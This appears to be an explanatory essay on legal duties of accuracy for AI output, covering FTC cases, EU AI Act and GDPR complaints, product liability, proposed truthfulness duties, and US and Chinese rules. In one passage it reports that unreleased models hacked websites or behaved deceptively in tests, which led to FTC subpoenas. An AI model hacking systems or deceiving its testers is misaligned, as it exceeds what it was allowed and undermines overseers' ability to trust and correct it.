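A rate that low is very hard to verify. Even if a tester found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Someone with medical knowledge would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

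The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had firmer evidence against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98 per cent accuracy, but the commission alleged that independent testing had found 53 per cent on general text, barely better than chance if half the samples came from AI. Workado also said it had trained the tool on a wide range of writing, while the commission alleged that the training suited it only to academic text. The final order, of August 2025, barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers. It did not require Workado to pay anything, so writers whom the tool had falsely identified as using AI received no compensation under the order.

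DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to an order, finalised in February 2025, that required it to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. Because the case rested on claims that the company could not support, the FTC did not have to prove that any particular piece of legal advice was wrong.

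The FTC came closer to regulating output in 2024, when it accused Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews, of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers. The reviews contained specific details that users had never supplied. But the commission set aside its order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

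State lawsuits now combine false chatbot output with misleading advertising. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for marketing ChatGPT as safe, and cited dangerous medical advice among its examples, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bad output can therefore help prove that an advertisement was misleading. But an agency has fewer advertising claims to challenge when a company advertises less, even if its chatbot is often wrong.

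### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the inquiry quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had begun the inquiry that summer, and that it confirmed the subpoenas but would not discuss the inquiry. On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

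Output accuracy is not among the reported subjects. It could still come up if the marketing materials contain claims about reliability, but the reports mention none.

In an earlier inquiry into possible harm to people's reputations and data, the FTC requested all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about the accuracy of its products, along with any research into how consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. The commission had been investigating OpenAI's compliance with consumer-protection law since 2023, Claims Journal (2025) reported in September.

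### Losses that nobody claims

Suppose a shop's chatbot misstates a delivery charge and costs each of 200,000 customers C$5. Together they lose C$1 million, but hardly anyone would pay C$125 in tribunal fees to try to recover C$5. A class action could combine their claims, but the chatbot may have worded its answer differently for each customer, and the shop could argue that each must prove what they read and whether they relied on it. An agency could act for all of them, but in the cases above agencies mostly looked at companies' advertising.

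Some victims never discover the error. Moffatt learned that the chatbot was wrong when Air Canada refused the refund. If a chatbot told an eligible customer that no discount existed, that customer would probably pay full price and never ask again. The company would have no complaint to investigate, even though its chat records might contain thousands of similar answers.

The testing body that "Truthful AI" proposed could find errors like these by asking the chatbot about discounts and comparing its answers with the company's policy. Neither *Moffatt* nor the orders against Workado and DoNotPay required a company to search its records for other people its AI had misled.

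## Does any law require AI systems to be accurate?

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently for as long as they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover most chatbots. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. The article sets no minimum figure and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

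According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime or misstates a refund rule would normally fall outside these groups.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 15 concerns the system's overall performance, not each answer. Suppose a hiring tool's instructions correctly state that it classifies 92 per cent of applicants accurately. It will misjudge about 80 of every 1,000 applicants. If 92 per cent is an appropriate level of accuracy for that task, those errors do not breach the article.

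None of this applies yet. The first duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

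The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers must document them, and those whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train must also test for and reduce "systemic risks". *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found that none of these rules requires developers to design models that give truthful answers. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but this rule does not cover whether its answers are true.

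The Act offers little to someone who has already suffered harm. In the case about Google's AI Overviews, LG München I observed that, so far as the Act applied, it only allowed the publishers to complain to a market surveillance authority. The publishers won under ordinary German law instead.

### The accuracy principle in data-protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf (noyb, 2025).

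The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. Organisations that decide how to use personal data must keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

The accuracy principle suits Holmen better than defamation law. He was the only person known to have read the answer, so he would struggle to prove publication in a defamation claim. The accuracy principle does not require him to show that anyone else saw the claim or that it harmed him.

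When Holmen complained to OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply, according to noyb. OpenAI's terms warn that output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb's complaint describes this as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the law. That goes a little far, because the law requires only reasonable steps to correct errors. A regulator would have to consider what OpenAI could have done, such as making the model search the web before describing a private person, or making it decline to answer. In the complaint, noyb accepts that OpenAI later added web search and that this may have made the same falsehood less likely.

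Holmen has asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about him. He also asks it to temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of his data, and suggests a fine. Deleting one conversation is easy, but changing the model is harder because the model probably never stored the murder story as a record that someone could correct. OpenAI could block answers containing his name, but that would also suppress true statements about him and anyone who shares his name.

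The complaint was still pending about 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. noyb had argued that Norway should decide it because OpenAI's Irish office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead by June 2025. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy began in Austria in 2024, also went to Ireland, and was still open 19 months later, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

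OpenAI may also have a more basic defence, that the invented statements about Holmen were not personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a good reply, because he asked a factual question and received what looked like a news summary.

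Regulators have produced few rulings that could settle such questions. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine had been Europe's only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and the violations the article lists, such as missing age checks, do not include inaccuracy. Informal pressure achieved more, as OpenAI added a privacy notice, age checks and a way for people to keep their data out of training within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023.

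Companies cannot rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. For that reason, LG München I held that the publishers could not rely on the principle.

### Strict liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written for physical goods and electricity, and makes clear that software, including AI used online, is a product, so strict liability extends to defective AI systems. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

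The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT accused of embezzlement, nor Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for flights, would have had a claim. A European with injuries like those of Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who nearly died of blood clots, would at least have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers.

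It is less clear whether bad advice can make software defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that, under the old directive, the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product.

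A developer could argue that a wrong medical answer is information, like the column. The patient could reply that the software is the product, and that it is defective if it generates dangerous answers. The patient's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot's design helps determine what advice it gives, while the paper a column is printed on has no effect on the column's advice. Courts cannot settle the point under the new rules until those rules apply.

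In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. The withdrawal may have made little difference to people harmed by false statements. Wachter and colleagues had pointed out that the presumption applied only if a company had breached a relevant duty, and that language-model developers had no duty to make their systems truthful. The disclosure rule also would not have covered general-purpose models by default.

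New York's Assembly Bill A222 would address the financial losses that the EU directive leaves out. As introduced in January 2025, it would prevent businesses from disclaiming liability when a chatbot gives a customer materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a financial loss. Like the Air Canada decision, it would hold the deployer responsible.

### A duty to tell the truth

All these laws apply only if there is an identifiable victim or a particular kind of system is involved. Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute are more concerned about small errors that do no obvious damage to anyone but gradually degrade what a society knows. They call this careless speech, meaning speech "that lacks appropriate care for truth".

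Text counts as careless speech if it answers a factual prompt, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of these defects: it contains a false statement, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, relies on one school of thought, or cites sources that are missing or do not support it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot explained why the former UK prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. The chatbot linked to an article that discussed the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and it had mixed them up.

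Wachter and colleagues expect such errors to accumulate as people repeat them and developers train new models on the results. Majority views may also crowd out minority ones, because a model tends to generate whatever its training data contains most often. These harms are hard to sue over because someone who learns a slightly wrong version of history has lost no money, and no single claimant bears the damage to public knowledge.

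Researchers who searched EU law for a duty to tell the truth found only scattered ones. Journalists, scientists, advertisers and archives have some duties to be accurate, but these are often vague or specific to a profession, and human-rights law mainly binds governments. The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or host other people's content, whereas a language model generates its own. The most promising precedent the researchers found was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. A Munich court has since held Google liable for whole AI-written summaries, though still only because the summaries harmed particular companies.

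Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would require developers of general-purpose models, and of commercial applications built on them, to align their systems with reliable sources. They would also have to make a diverse and representative range of sources a design goal. Both would be done through open and democratic processes.

This duty is broader than the negligent-falsehood standard. If a student asks for the main theories of justice and the chatbot describes only Western ones, the answer may be careless speech even if every sentence is true and there is no negligent falsehood. The same applies to a true statement that misleads by leaving out essential context. Evans and colleagues would handle such statements mainly by letting users ask whether the conversation was misleading.

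The extra breadth makes the duty harder to enforce. Evaluators can score an answer about whether a hat blocks UV light, but to score one about theories of justice, they would need a view on how much space each theory deserves. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless speech. A regulator could more easily check a developer's process, for example whether the developer tests its model's citations and measures how often the model expresses unwarranted confidence.

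### Who decides what is true?

Both proposals give someone the power to decide when an AI system has said something false. Evans and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal and compared its worst version to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

A body that judges whether AI statements are true could become politically biased even without an openly authoritarian government. Politicians might appoint sympathetic people to it, who then make some partisan rulings that later rulings cite as precedent. The body might also use AI systems to help it judge, and choose systems it has already certified as truthful by its own flawed standard. The original bias could then last for a long time. Rules for AI might also spread to people, for instance if employers began to expect staff to have an AI assistant vouch for what they say.

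Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards. AI systems should be free to express almost any view with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the official adjudicator would probably call the statement false. They regard a rule that bans an opinion whatever the caveat as a warning sign. Adjudicators should rely on evidence rather than precedent, so that they can correct themselves. Several adjudicators might be harder to control than one, although each extra adjudicator is another that someone could capture. A decentralised system like Wikipedia or a prediction market might avoid that problem.

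Evans and colleagues also worried that a standard could put honest companies at a disadvantage if they spend heavily on compliance while others evade the rules cheaply. One option is for the government to set the standard and license competing private regulators to enforce it. The researchers saw these dangers as a reason to think about standards early, since some rules on AI falsehoods would probably develop anyway.

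### Truth-seeking AI in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

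Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as the AI model it cites that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images. A government is entitled to want accurate tools, and the order covers only what the government buys. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance also relies largely on documentation, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report bad output.

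The critics' best evidence is the order's wording. Its examples of ideology that distorts AI output come from diversity, equity and inclusion, and include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. How far either explains differences in hiring, for example, is partly an empirical question, but the order classes both as ideology in advance. The officials who judge compliance also answer to the president who wrote the definition. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to keep a federal contract could affect the public too.

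The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty resembles the hedging that Evans and colleagues wanted to allow. But the order lacks their main protection against capture, which was an adjudicator with some independence from the government in power.

A second order, issued in December 2025, aims to limit state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides laws that require such changes. The order's example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, may force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

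Supporters have a point when a model estimates something measurable. If a lender's AI correctly predicts that 8 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, a law requiring it to report 5 per cent would make it less truthful. Many outputs are harder to classify. A hiring system trained on past decisions may accurately predict whom the previous managers would have chosen without accurately predicting who would do the job well. If Colorado required the company to change those scores, the state would not clearly be suppressing a truth.

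The legal argument is also uncertain. Under the commission's own test for deception, a company that adjusts its scores and explains why may not have misled anyone. A policy statement also cannot cancel a state statute. A court would have to agree that federal law overrides the statute.

### Accuracy and politics in China

China's rules for public generative-AI services, in force since August 2023, come closer to a general duty of accuracy than anything in the EU or the United States. Providers must take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable and to improve the truthfulness of their training data. An earlier draft would have required the content itself to be true and accurate, but the final wording is more practical. The Hangzhou court considered that final wording in the case about the invented campus.

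The same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list starts with violations of core socialist values and includes serious inaccuracy near the end, as a risk for services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

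Supporters of the Chinese approach can argue that fabricated news and medical advice spread quickly, and that a regulator can act before anyone has to sue. The rules also exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public. These are reasonable arguments for an accuracy duty, but they do not justify having the same regulator enforce political loyalty.

The two duties conflict whenever a true answer is politically unacceptable. In January 2025, journalists found that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The chatbot could withhold this well-documented fact and still pass the test in "Truthful AI", because a refusal is not a falsehood. But it would fail the safeguard about opinions, because no caveat would make a frank answer acceptable to the authorities.
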